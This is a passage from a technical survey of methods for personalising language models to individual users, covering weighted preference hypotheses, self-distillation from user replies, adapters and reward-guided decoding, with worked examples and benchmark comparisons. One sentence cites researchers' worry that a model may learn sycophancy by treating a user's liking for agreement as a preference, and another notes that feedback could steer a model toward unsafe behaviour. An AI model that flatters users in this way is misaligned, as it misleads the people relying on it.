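On Monday evening, Ana asks from home for an email to a client and chooses the shorter of two drafts. Under the work-questions hypothesis, the shorter draft scores 0.85 higher, which gives her choice a probability of 0.7. The office-hours hypothesis doesn't cover evenings, so the drafts score equally and the probability is 0.5. Under the formulas-only hypothesis, the longer draft scores higher because an email isn't a formula, and the probability of her choice is only 0.2. Multiplying each probability by the prior weight of 1/3 gives 0.233, 0.167 and 0.067. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.467, gives the new weights.

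On Tuesday morning at the office, she asks when insurers began to use life tables, a question that mixes work and history. She again chooses the shorter answer. The table shows both updates.

| Hypothesis: Ana wants short answers... | Starting weight | Probability of Monday's choice | Weight after Monday | Probability of Tuesday's choice | Weight after Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to work questions | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
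| during office hours | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| only for formulas | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

If the system had set the weights from Tuesday's choice alone, as the formula used by Kim and colleagues does, the office-hours hypothesis would have led by 0.47 to 0.35. Multiplying by the old weights keeps Monday's evidence and leaves the two hypotheses almost level, which is reasonable because neither choice clearly distinguished them. A question about the Peace of Westphalia during her lunch break would be more informative, because only the office-hours hypothesis predicts that she would want a short answer.

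The formulas-only hypothesis has a seventh of the leading hypothesis's weight, but it would overtake the leader after three choices to which it gave twice the probability that the leader did. It could not recover this way if a summary had left it out.

To decide whether to resample, the system calculates the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1 / (0.48² + 0.45² + 0.07²) ≈ 2.3

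This number would be 3 if the weights were equal and 1 if a single hypothesis held all the weight. Zhang and colleagues resample when it falls below half the number of hypotheses, which would be 1.5 here, so Ana's three hypotheses would all stay. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it would be about 1.2, and the system would resample. Most or all of the new set would then be copies of the leading hypothesis. After merging the copies, the system could use the free slots for new hypotheses, such as that Ana also cares about tone or worked examples. The merged hypothesis should keep the combined weight of its copies. Otherwise, a new hypothesis about tone could start with the same weight as one that many choices support.

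Suppose the conversation ends after Tuesday's choice. How much it changes long-term memory depends on the consolidation weight

α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) · √(1 − H)

where n is the number of informative exchanges and H measures how evenly the weight is spread, from 0 when one hypothesis holds it all to 1 when all are equal. For Ana, n is 2 and H is about 0.81, so α is 0.86 × 0.43, or about 0.37. Each hypothesis's weight in memory becomes (1 − α) times its old value plus α times its weight at the end of the conversation. If memory already held the work-questions hypothesis at 0.20, it would rise to 0.63 × 0.20 + 0.37 × 0.48, or about 0.30. A conversation that left all the hypotheses equally likely would have an α of 0 and change nothing.

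Memory also records where each hypothesis applies. If a hypothesis keeps predicting the user's choices well across different subjects, the system gradually applies it more widely. In an example from PRISM, the system had learned from a participant's questions about relationships that they valued self-care. When the participant later asked about a creative block, the system suggested small exercises without pressure or guilt.

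To answer a new question, the system combines its current hypotheses with up to five from memory and turns them into a short profile. The model that writes the answer still receives a summary, but the alternative hypotheses remain in storage for the next choice.

### How well HyperTrace predicts choices

Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on the 50 users they sampled from each of PRISM and PersonaMem-v2. After each exchange, every method could learn from the user's choice before predicting the next one. HyperTrace and the other methods used GPT-5, except Hydra, a small ranking model trained on 1,000 exchanges from outside the test sample. The running summary was a list of up to ten bullet points, revised after each choice. Shen and colleagues adapted HyPerAlign to extract five hypotheses from the whole interaction history before each prediction. The table gives the percentage of choices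 predicted correctly after the first 20 exchanges.

| Method | PRISM | PersonaMem-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTrace | 61.4% | 37.7% |
| Running summary | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| Latest five exchanges in the prompt | 51.6% | 29.2% |
| Hydra | 50.8% | 26.2% |
| HyPerAlign | 49.6% | 29.0% |
| Five most similar past exchanges in the prompt | 46.9% | 27.9% |

HyperTrace is seven points more accurate than the running summary on both datasets. But the PRISM users had only 1,206 exchanges in total, so at most about 200 came after a user's twentieth. An accuracy based on 200 choices has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and for PersonaMem-v2 the margin is about five. All the methods were tested on the same choices, which makes the differences between them more reliable than these margins suggest. The similar lead on two very different datasets also makes luck a less likely explanation. Still,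 establishing the size of the advantage would take a larger test.

The PRISM percentages should also be compared with chance. According to Kirk and colleagues, participants rated up to four responses to their opening message but only two at each later turn. If a quarter of the exchanges are openings, guessing would be right about 44% of the time. HyPerAlign and the method that retrieves similar exchanges are not far above that. Some choices are impossible to predict, because when a participant gave two responses the same top rating, one of them was randomly marked as the chosen response in the dataset.

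The same change in format makes HyperTrace seem to learn faster on PRISM than it does. Its accuracy rose by 22 points from the first exchange, but guessing alone would have improved by about 19 points because the choices went from four options to mostly two. PersonaMem-v2 is a cleaner test because guessing is right 25% of the time throughout. HyperTrace's accuracy there rose from 22% to 38%. The starting figure is imprecise because it comes from 50 choices, but the system clearly learned something about these users.

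A method that predicted users' choices well did not always describe the users best. A language model scored each method's final profile from 0 to 5 by comparing it with what the dataset recorded about the user. HyperTrace scored highest on PRISM, with 4.19, compared with 3.94 for HyPerAlign and 3.91 for the running summary. On PersonaMem-v2, HyPerAlign scored 4.38 and HyperTrace 4.36.

The comparison didn't include a pooled reward model, even though such models beat most personalised methods on PRISM in tests by Cai and colleagues and by Ryan and colleagues. Hydra is the nearest equivalent, but it had little training data. The results therefore support HyperTrace over other methods that keep their record of the user as text. They don't show whether an organisation with data on thousands of users' choices should prefer HyperTrace to ordinary reward modelling.

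### What each part contributes

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of HyperTrace one at a time and repeated the PRISM test.

| Version | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% |
| No topic labels | 55.7% |
| No long-term memory, only the five current hypotheses | 54.9% |
| Current weights copied to memory without gradual consolidation | 54.6% |
| No skipping of uninformative exchanges | 50.5% |

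Skipping some exchanges had the largest effect. When the system processed the 49% of PRISM exchanges that it normally skips, accuracy fell by 11 points and the cost per exchange rose by almost half. Many of the skipped exchanges offered a choice between a good response and a plainly worse one, so the system would have learned little about the individual from them. A designer could add the same filter to a running summary, which is otherwise updated after every choice. Shen and colleagues did not test that combination, so part of HyperTrace's lead may come from the filter rather than the hypotheses.

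Removing any other part lowered accuracy to about that of the running summary. The parts may work only in combination, but with so few choices, the full system's 61.4% may also have been somewhat lucky. A cheaper configuration, which uses a smaller model for the easier steps, scored 58.8%.

When Shen and colleagues withheld 80% of the choices, the accuracy of this cheaper version of HyperTrace fell by only three points, to 55.7%, while the running summary's fell from 54.4% to 45.8%. HyperTrace was therefore about as accurate with a fifth of the choices as the summary was with all of them. It was also more accurate than the summary, by 53.0% to 42.2%, among the 20 PRISM users who had the most conversations and so changed subject most often.

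Kim and colleagues paraphrase hypotheses that become too similar. When Shen and colleagues tried this instead of replacing duplicates with new axes, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.0%. It fell to 56.2% when they had five different language models each revise one hypothesis. Both tests covered only 28 users, so differences this small could be due to chance. There is still a good reason to prefer new axes, because two wordings of one idea predict the same choices and waste a slot.

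None of these tests gave the five hypotheses equal weights while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much the weighting contributes. The comparison with HyPerAlign comes closest, but that system also lacked the filter and the long-term memory. The number puzzles suggest that weights should help. Hwang and colleagues, who rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for confidence, found that a running set of hypotheses beat a running summary in eight of nine settings. A test with equal weights would be easy to run and would settle whether steps 3 to 5 are worth the resources they use.

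### Choices the system can learn from

HyperTrace updates its hypotheses only when a user chooses between candidate responses. Most assistants give one answer at a time, so an ordinary day of conversations would not change its hypotheses about Ana. If she tells the assistant an answer is too long, HyperTrace has no rejected alternative to score. Shen and colleagues list verbal criticism and implicit behaviour among the kinds of evidence HyperTrace cannot yet use directly.

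An assistant could sometimes offer two answers and let the user choose. The test with 80% of choices withheld suggests that doing this for one question in five might be enough. For Ana's 20 questions a day, that would mean four comparisons and about four minutes of reading. A system could avoid this extra work by treating Ana's corrected draft as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one, much as Misra and colleagues do when they train models on edits. It would still need to filter out factual corrections, which don't reflect her tastes.

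### Why the weights are not calibrated probabilities

It would be safer to read a weight of 0.48 on the work-questions hypothesis as a ranking than as a 48% chance that the hypothesis is true.

The weights always add up to 1, even if every hypothesis is wrong. If Ana actually picks whichever answer has fewer bullet points, the system will still divide all the weight among its three hypotheses about length. A simple check is to look at the sums from step 5, which are the probabilities that the hypotheses together gave to her choices. The sum was 0.467 on Monday, slightly worse than a coin flip, and 0.63 on Tuesday. If the sums stay near 0.5 over many two-way choices, the system needs new hypotheses, even if one of the current ones has nearly all the weight.

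The weights also depend on the arbitrary scale of the model's scores. A language model has no natural unit for scoring how well an email suits someone, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats a difference of 1 as odds of about 2.7 to 1. If the model's scores had been twice as far apart, the formulas-only hypothesis would have ended at less than 1% instead of 7% on the same evidence. A developer can correct this by collecting choices from many users and checking whether responses given a 70% chance of being chosen are chosen 70% of the time. If they are chosen less often, dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

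Rescaling can't correct a consistent bias towards one hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, but the model gives each of Ana's choices a probability of 0.7 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Multiplied over ten choices, that small error becomes odds of 29 to 1 in favour of the first. Ten requests for nearly identical emails have a similar effect, because the system counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

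Shen and colleagues checked that the model's judgements are repeatable. Given the same evidence twice, GPT-5 repeated about 4.4 of its five hypotheses, and its repeated scores were very similar. They note that repeatability is not evidence of calibration, since a model can repeat the same mistake. Individual choices tended to move the weights only slightly. On a scale where 0 means equal support for all five hypotheses and 1 means one hypothesis has all the support, the average choice scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for Ana's choice on Monday.

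Revising the hypotheses causes a subtler problem, because the model rewrites each one after seeing the latest choice (step 2) and then raises its weight if the new wording predicts that same choice (step 5). The new wording also keeps the weight given to the old one. A full sequential Monte Carlo algorithm corrects for how it generated its hypotheses, but Kim and colleagues omit that correction because most commercial models don't provide the probabilities it requires.

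One version of Zhang and colleagues' system usually rejects a revision that predicts the current examples worse than the old wording did. Without this test, accuracy on the even-sum task fell from 97% to 75%. For Ana, the system could keep her last ten or twenty choices and accept a new wording only if it predicted them at least as well as the old one.

Finally, the hypotheses may be compatible. In one PRISM conversation, a user asked for a recipe using tortillas, canned salmon and several other ingredients, and chose a short recipe for a baked dish. HyperTrace's five hypotheses were that the user wanted concise instructions, a baked dish, all the listed ingredients, brief serving suggestions and no digressions. All five can be true at once, but one can gain weight only if others lose it. Adding new axes makes this more common, because a hypothesis about tone can be true alongside one about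 length. A designer could instead give each axis its own set of weights, so that evidence about how long Ana likes her emails would not reduce the system's confidence that she likes them formal.

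## Training a model to use its summaries or hypotheses

HyperTrace puts a short profile in the prompt and relies on the language model to act on it, which small models often do poorly. Hwang and colleagues gave three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters a simulated user's past flight choices and asked which of three new flights the user would take. The models were right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Adding a carefully revised set of hypotheses about the user raised accuracy by only 4.6 points on average. Training the models to use such hypotheses added another 25 points.

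The training method is self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the output it would produce if it had extra information. For personalisation, this information can be what the user says next.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Suppose Ana asks for an email to a client, the model opens it with pleasantries, and she replies "Shorter, please." The same model would have written a better email if it had seen that reply first.

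The method therefore runs one model in two roles. The student has the conversation up to Ana's request. The teacher has the same conversation plus her reply, which the prompt presents as a future message that should guide the answer. The teacher doesn't write a new email. It goes through the student's email and, at each position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then reduces this loss:

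L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | sᵢ) ‖ π̄(· | sᵢ, o) )

Here π is the model, sᵢ is the conversation plus the part of the email before position i, and o is Ana's reply. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The bar means that each update holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and changes only the student's.

Suppose the student gives three possible first words, "I", "Attached" and "Please", probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The teacher, knowing that Ana wants something shorter, gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The divergence at this position is

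0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.2) ≈ 0.82

If an update moved the student to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence would fall to 0.16. In practice, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a shortcut and compute a score only for the word the student wrote. If that word was "I", its score is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes it less likely. A positive score would make it more likely. On average, the shortcut produces the same update as the full formula.

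If Ana's next message is unrelated to the email, such as a request to multiply two numbers, the teacher and student give almost the same probabilities, so the model hardly changes. This lets the method ignore many uninformative exchanges without the separate filter that HyperTrace needs.

It also needs no reward model, because it relies instead on the model's own ability to interpret a complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the training maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that the model adjusts its answers by Bayes' rule when it gets the extra message. The earlier tests with flights and coin flips give some reason to doubt that small models do this accurately.

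In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to write summaries for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200, more than 95%. It did at least as well as the original model did when given a full description of the user in its prompt. However, another Qwen3 model both played the user and judged the results.

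Real users give less feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on real conversations, to improve them in general rather than for any one person. They got their best results by training on about 3% of the conversations, chosen for signs of feedback such as complaints or requests for revision. If Ana had 20 conversations a day and gave one usable reply in 3% of them, she would take almost three months to give 50 of them.

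The method cannot distinguish good feedback from bad, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could gradually steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Hwang and colleagues worry about sycophancy, since when a user likes being agreed with, a model may treat that as a preference to satisfy.

### Reconsidering several sets of hypotheses at once

Training directly on conversations leaves no readable record of what the model has learned about the user. HypReflect, the system by Hwang and colleagues, adds written hypotheses.

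1. It splits the user's history into chunks, each holding as many complete exchanges as fit within a token limit.
2. For each chunk separately, the model writes up to three or five hypotheses, depending on the task. Each has a confidence weight from 1 to 5.
3. The model compares up to five of these sets side by side. It first writes a short assessment of which hypotheses agree, conflict or lack support, and then writes one refined set.
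4. From the sixth chunk onwards, the model compares the latest four sets with an older refined set, which stands in for everything before them.
5. The system trains the model by self-distillation, with the refined set H in both prompts.

The loss becomes

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | sᵢ, H) ‖ π̄(· | sᵢ, H, o) )

Because the student also has the hypotheses, it can learn to connect "wants short answers to work questions" with the kind of email Ana's reply calls for.

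Step 3 replaces amending a single running set. The table shows how amending might lose a preference over five chunks of Ana's history. Weights are in brackets.

| Chunk | What happens | Hypotheses from this chunk alone | Running set after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several evenings of history, with requests for more detail | Likes long answers about history (4) | Likes long answers about history (4) |
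| 2 | Formulas at work | Wants short answers to work questions (4) | Short answers at work (4); long answers about history (4) |
| 3 | Emails at work | Wants short emails (4) | Short answers at work (5); long answers about history (3) |
| 4 | More work, and one tired evening when she asks for a shorter answer about history | Wants short answers (3) | Wants short answers (5) |
| 5 | Emails at work | Wants short emails (4) | Wants short answers (5) |

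At the fourth chunk, the amending model drops the preference about history, and nothing in the fifth chunk would restore it. A model that compares all five sets still has the first one, so it can detect that the first and fourth sets conflict and that the other evidence for brevity comes from work. A sensible refined set would record that Ana wants short answers to work questions (5), likes long answers about history (3), and may want shorter ones when she is tired (1).

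This protection doesn't last long for a heavy user. At 20 questions a day and 500 tokens an answer, Ana would fill five chunks of 4,096 tokens in about two days. After that, her early preferences remain only in refined sets. But each refined set draws on one from four chunks earlier, so information passes through fewer rewrites. By the fiftieth chunk, evidence from the first has gone through 13 rounds of reconsideration, compared with 49 amendments of a running set. If each rewrite had a 2% chance of losing a sentence, as in the earlier example, the sentence would be kept 77% of the time with reconsideration and 37% with amendment.

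The written assessment in step 3 also seems to help. On flight choices, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across two models, compared with merging the sets directly. In one example, the sets wrongly suggested that a user disliked expensive flights, and direct merging kept this mistake. The assessment included the fact that the user kept choosing later, longer and more expensive flights, and the top refined hypothesis matched the user's hidden preferences exactly.

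### Summaries, hypotheses and raw history compared

Hwang and colleagues tested several kinds of user record on three tasks. In the first, a language model played eight users with different tastes in style and commented on each answer. The second used questions from people whose interests and circumstances had come up in earlier conversations. The third was the flight task. The table gives averages over the three models. The first two columns show how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's, and the third shows how often the model picked the right flight.

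| What the model has during training and use | Style feedback | Questions from known users | Flight choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent raw history | 86.8% | 63.4% | 70.0% |
| Amended summary | 84.5% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Amended hypotheses | 86.6% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| Refined hypotheses | 88.5% | 66.6% | 70.8% |
| Refined hypotheses and summary | 90.1% | 67.8% | 71.5% |

Amended hypotheses beat amended summaries in eight of the nine settings (three tasks with three models), and amended summaries did worse than raw history in six. Refined hypotheses beat raw history in eight settings on their own and in all nine when combined with a summary. The case for refining hypotheses instead of amending them is weaker, since refined hypotheses beat amended ones in only six settings.

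Many of the differences are small. Refined hypotheses scored between 0.7 points below and 4.4 points above raw history. With a summary added, they scored 0.4 to 6.5 points above it. The largest differences came from amended summaries on the flight task, where two of the models scored 11.3 and 7.4 points lower than with raw history.

The smallest gaps could be chance. On flights, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.0% with refined hypotheses and 73.8% with raw history. It scored 76.0% with refined hypotheses in the separate test of the written assessment, so the same method's score can apparently differ by two points between tests.

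When a history exceeded the token limit, the raw-history version kept only the latest part. The limit was 1,024 tokens for two of the tasks and 4,096 for the style task, and a commercial model could read far more. On flights, accuracy generally rose as the limit grew, so a longer history might close some of the gap. On the style task, however, the raw-history version still got worse in later interactions when the limit was doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

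None of the tasks involved real people reacting to answers written for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, played the users in the style task and judged the answers in the first two tasks. Two other judges ranked the methods in the same order on part of the style task, but under one of them, the lead of refined hypotheses over amended ones shrank from 2.7 points to 0.8. The second task gave the teacher the user's profile data instead of the next message, so it doesn't test learning from conversation in the same way.

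### What training adds

Hypotheses added little on flights, even after training. Training produced a 25-point gain, but training on raw history alone reached 70.0%, and refined hypotheses raised that by less than a point. On this task, the models mainly needed to learn how to infer preferences from choices.

Training also seems to make a model better at writing hypotheses. When Hwang and colleagues gave untrained models the hypotheses that trained models had written, flight accuracy rose by 11.5 points, compared with 4.6 points when the untrained models wrote their own. A provider might therefore train a small model to write hypotheses for a larger one that it cannot train, though the experiment only tested transfer between two versions of the same model.

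For the second and third tasks, Hwang and colleagues trained one model on many users together. Given refined hypotheses and a summary, this model did slightly better on questions from people who weren't in its training data (68.7%) than on questions from people who were (67.8%). It had learned to use descriptions in general, so a new user such as Ana would need only a description. For the style task, they trained a separate model for each user. This puts some of the user's preferences into the weights, where they are harder to undo than a sentence in a description.

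An improvement over the untrained model doesn't show how much the teacher's extra information contributed. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics, with a teacher that reasoned at length and a student that answered directly. A small Qwen model improved by 3.1 points when the teacher had a worked solution, but also by 1.8 points when the teacher had no solution and by 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem.

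*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on personalised answers, with a clearer result. The researchers gave the teacher a list of points that a particular user wanted an answer to cover, while the student had only the question and the user's past questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well answers covered those points, the trained models averaged 0.56 and the untrained ones 0.45. When the researchers shuffled the lists so that each question had another user's list, the average was 0.44, no better than without training. The comparison by Hwang and colleagues has no such control. Training HypReflect on next messages from the wrong users would show how much of its gain is personal and how much comes from preferences that most people share.

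### Whether it costs less than learning a reward

Hwang and colleagues say that self-distillation takes less computation than optimising a reward. This is plausible, since a reward model has to be trained and then used to score many sampled answers, while self-distillation mostly reuses past conversations. But none of the six variants in their main comparison learns a reward model, so the experiment cannot show this. HypReflect also uses computation to write and refine hypotheses, which the researchers list as a limitation. Each experiment took up to 17 hours, including evaluation.

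Two papers from outside personalisation compare self-distillation with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on tasks for AI agents, and their results on speed differ. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), self-distillation of the kind Kleine Buening and colleagues use took 11.8 GPU-hours and GRPO took 41.2. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared a range of alternatives with GRPO and found that they took longer in 112 of 120 comparisons, and also performed worse in 58 of those 112. The time needed evidently depends on the task and the version of the method, so a designer would have to measure it.

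The evidence on quality is better. Qiu and colleagues compared their self-distillation method with reinforcement learning that maximises a score for covering the user's points. Self-distillation did better on average with all four models, with an overall mean of 0.56 against 0.47. Both methods need a list of what each user wants from each answer, which ordinary conversations don't supply.

### Putting the history itself into the weights

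HypReflect keeps its description of the user as text. *TSUBASA* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tried to move more of that information into the weights by training a separate model for each user. The model writes questions and answers about the user's past conversations, and training then uses those questions. The teacher has the full history, while the student must learn to answer from the question alone.

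Zhang and Wang tested models on questions about long conversations, scoring answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 12.0 without notes, compared with 6.1 after ordinary training on the transcripts. An untrained model with three relevant notes in its prompt scored 31.8, and combining the training with the notes raised this to 34.5. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training added only about 0.3 points to the score with notes alone. For facts such as Ana's employer, a note in the prompt is therefore much more reliable than training, and training may add almost nothing for a strong model that already has the notes.

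*MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses texts that users have already written, so it needs no feedback. The teacher has the text a person wrote for a task, such as a headline or a paper's abstract, while the student has the task and some of the person's earlier writing. The student writes its own version, and MIRROR uses the teacher's probabilities to correct it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce the person's text word for word. One adapter serves all users.

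MIRROR's main benefit seems to be that it damages the model less than ordinary fine-tuning does. An LLM judge scored the content and style of texts written by a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks. MIRROR beat ordinary fine-tuning on all three, but it beat the untrained model only on abstracts, by 7.75 to 7.72. A variant with extra training on names, numbers and technical terms beat the untrained model on abstracts and narrowly on paper titles, but not on headlines. The model also lost less of its ability on writing tasks outside its training data with MIRROR than with fine-tuning. Like other methods that learn from writing samples, MIRROR is better suited to drafting text in Ana's name than to answering her questions.

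## Producing personalised responses and counting the computing cost

A system can use a user model to personalise a response in six ways. Each changes the prompt, the choice between finished drafts, the choice of each word, or the language model itself. The form of the user model limits which of these are possible. A summary of Ana's preferences can go straight into a prompt, but a language model cannot read her reward weights, so a system has to use them to score text.

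### Prompts and multiple drafts

The simplest method is to put text about Ana before her question. The text may be a summary, a profile drawn from several hypotheses, or a few examples of answers she has liked. The only set-up is writing the text, and updating it means replacing it. Each response takes slightly more computation because the model has to read the extra tokens. The method also works through a closed API, which lets developers send text to a model and receive its response but gives them no access to its weights.

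Best-of-N sampling uses a reward function instead. The model writes N answers to each question, the reward function scores them, and Ana sees the highest-scoring one. This also works through a closed API, as long as the developer runs the reward function separately. Updates take almost no computing because they change only a few weights, but the model has to write N answers for every one that Ana reads.

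Each extra draft helps less than the one before. If the drafts are independent, the best of N will on average score higher than N/(N + 1) of all the answers the model might write. That is 89% for eight drafts and 94% for sixteen, so doubling the number of drafts gains five points. The drafts also have to differ in the quality being selected for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, tried best-of-10 with humour as one of the aims. An automatic humour score rose only from −0.92 to −0.78, presumably because the model rarely wrote anything funny to pick. For Ana, a developer could ask the model for some terse drafts and some expansive ones.

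Adapting the reward function itself can take little computation. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward function built from several small scoring units, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. Personalising it requires retraining only the router. Doing so with 50 examples raised accuracy on a personalisation benchmark by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for a version whose training did not push the experts to differ from one another. Because the weights depend on the prompt, the reward function could in principle favour brevity for Ana's work questions and detail for her history questions.

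### Steering each word

Reward-guided decoding adjusts a response while the model is generating it, which avoids writing whole drafts and discarding most of them. PAD (personalized alignment at decoding-time), for example, applies the user's preferences to each token in turn.

1. The language model proposes its ten most likely next tokens.
2. A separate reward model scores each of them for how well it suits the user.
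3. The system combines the two and adds the best token to the answer.

The combined score of token a, after the text s so far, is

score(a) = log π(a | s) + β w · φ(a, s)

Here π is the language model's probability, w is the user's list of weights, φ is a list of features, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The second term has the same form as PReF's reward, except that it applies to one token instead of a finished response.

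Suppose Ana wants a short email. The language model gives the opening word "I" a probability of 0.5 and "Attached" a probability of 0.3, and the reward model scores them at −0.4 and +0.3. With β at 1, adding each word's log probability to its reward score gives −0.69 − 0.4 = −1.09 for "I" and −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90 for "Attached", so the email begins with "Attached".

Step 2 is the difficult one because a single word can't be terse, so a useful score has to reflect the kind of response the word will lead to. PAD trains a copy of a language model on about 225,000 examples of preferences such as helpfulness and humour. It then derives each token's features from how much more likely the token is in the trained copy than in the original model. The weights w come from a written description of the user's preferences, so adding a user requires no further training, and changing a preference takes one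 new sentence.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers to the unmodified model's 84% of the time when PAD aimed at one quality at a time, compared with 78% for stating the preference in the prompt. When the answers had to be helpful, harmless and funny at once, PAD scored 78% and prompting 76%. On a second set of questions, PAD led prompting by five points for single qualities and nine for all three. PAD's gains over prompting were therefore modest on GPT-4's judgements, though automatic reward models showed a much larger gain for humour. Setting β too high made the answers less helpful.

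Generating the test responses took 120 seconds with the ordinary model, 256 with PAD and 1,250 with best-of-10. Both methods doubled memory use, from about 17 to 34 gigabytes, because the reward model was as large as the language model. A provider could avoid most of best-of-10's delay by generating the ten drafts at the same time, but the amount of computation would stay the same. PAD requires control over every token, so it doesn't work through an ordinary closed API, as Shen and colleagues also mention.

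### Changing the model for each user

An adapter stores the user's preferences in extra weights, so the prompt doesn't need to describe the user. Creating or updating an adapter requires training, but generating a response with it takes little more computation than usual. The main obstacle is access, because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, according to its *Flagship models*, a pricing page for developers. Existing customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so a developer must retrain every user's adapter whenever that model changes, whereas a written summary can be reused with any new model.

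Before prompts worked as well as they do now, researchers tried to avoid training a model for every user by combining a few already trained ones. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained six versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each for one style of answer: simple enough for a child, written for PhD students, concise, thorough, friendly or unfriendly. For a user who wanted concise, friendly answers at a child's level, the system averaged the weights of the three matching models.

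With mixing, a provider would need 20 models to cover ten such pairs of opposites, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. Human raters preferred the merged models to prompting alone in 62.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. They slightly preferred a single model trained on all eight combinations, which won 56.2% against the merged models, although GPT-4's ratings slightly favoured the merged models. The method needs full access to the weights and handles only preferences for which someone has trained a model.

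*GistPilot* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) stores each user as a prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a language model reads a prompt, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values for each token in each layer, and later tokens use them. GistPilot creates 256 artificial slots of keys and values for each user and trains them directly. It first trains the slots to help the model reconstruct the user's history when most of the words are masked. It then refines them by distillation from a teacher model that is given the relevant record. A second model, shared by all users, reads the prefix and decides whether to answer at once or search the stored history, and what query to use if it searches.

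A prefix this short cannot hold much detail from a user's history, which averaged about 76,000 tokens among the users whose data trained the shared model. On LongMemEval, a test of recall over long chat histories, the model answered 10% of questions correctly with no information about the user, 16% with the prefix alone and 46% with ordinary search. The full system answered about three more questions in 500 than ordinary search, which is also 46% to the nearest percent. On PersonaBench, which asks about a user's attributes, tastes and relationships, the full system scored 31% and ordinary search 29%.

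GistPilot also includes a test that most personalisation papers lack, in which the system is given another user's prefix. Its score fell by 6 points on PersonaBench, so the prefix holds some personal information, but by less than 1 point on LongMemEval, where it hardly mattered whose prefix was used. Answers on PersonaBench took 14.6 seconds on average, compared with 22.8 for ordinary search, partly because the system skips unnecessary searches. To use a new fact about Ana, the system would have to retrain her prefix or rely on search to find the fact.

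| Route | Set-up | Update | Each response | Works through a closed API? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | None | Replace the text | Extra input tokens | Yes |
| Best of N | Train a shared reward function | Refit a few weights | N drafts, plus scoring | Yes |
| Reward-guided decoding | Train a shared reward model for tokens | Change the description or weights | About twice the time and memory | No |
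| Adapter | Train for each user | Train again | Slightly more than the shared model | Only where the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Merged models | Train one model per preference | Change the mixture | Same as one model, once merged | No |
| Stored prefix | Train for each user | Train again | 256 extra slots to read | No |

### When an accurate reward function guides badly

Best-of-N and guided decoding can only work as well as the reward function they use. Researchers usually judge a personal reward function by how often it picks the response the user preferred. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether this ranking accuracy predicts how well the function guides text generation.

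They introduced a second measure, policy accuracy. It is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score under the rule that the system uses while writing. For guided decoding, the score of a response y is

s(y) = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ) + λ r(yₜ) ]

where each term depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens, r is the reward for a token, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

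A reward function can rank two emails correctly, but the combined score can still favour the wrong one if the language model gives it a higher probability. Suppose the log-probabilities add up to −70 for the email Ana prefers and −60 for the other, while the rewards add up to +3 and −2. With the reward weight λ at 1, the totals are −67 and −62, so the other email scores higher. With λ at 3, they are −61 and −66, so the email Ana prefers scores higher.

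Rezk and colleagues used three datasets. Reddit TL;DR had 31 new users with 100 choices each, and PRISM had 139 new users with about 15 each. They built the third, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and paper titles, and it had 126 new users. Because Pref-LaMP includes the titles the researchers wrote, Rezk and colleagues could compare generated titles with them directly. They used ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100.

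The table shows results for the largest language model in each test, which had 1.7 billion parameters for Reddit and 7 billion for Pref-LaMP.

| Method | Reddit: ranking accuracy | Reddit: policy accuracy | Pref-LaMP: ranking accuracy | Pref-LaMP: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 46.0 |
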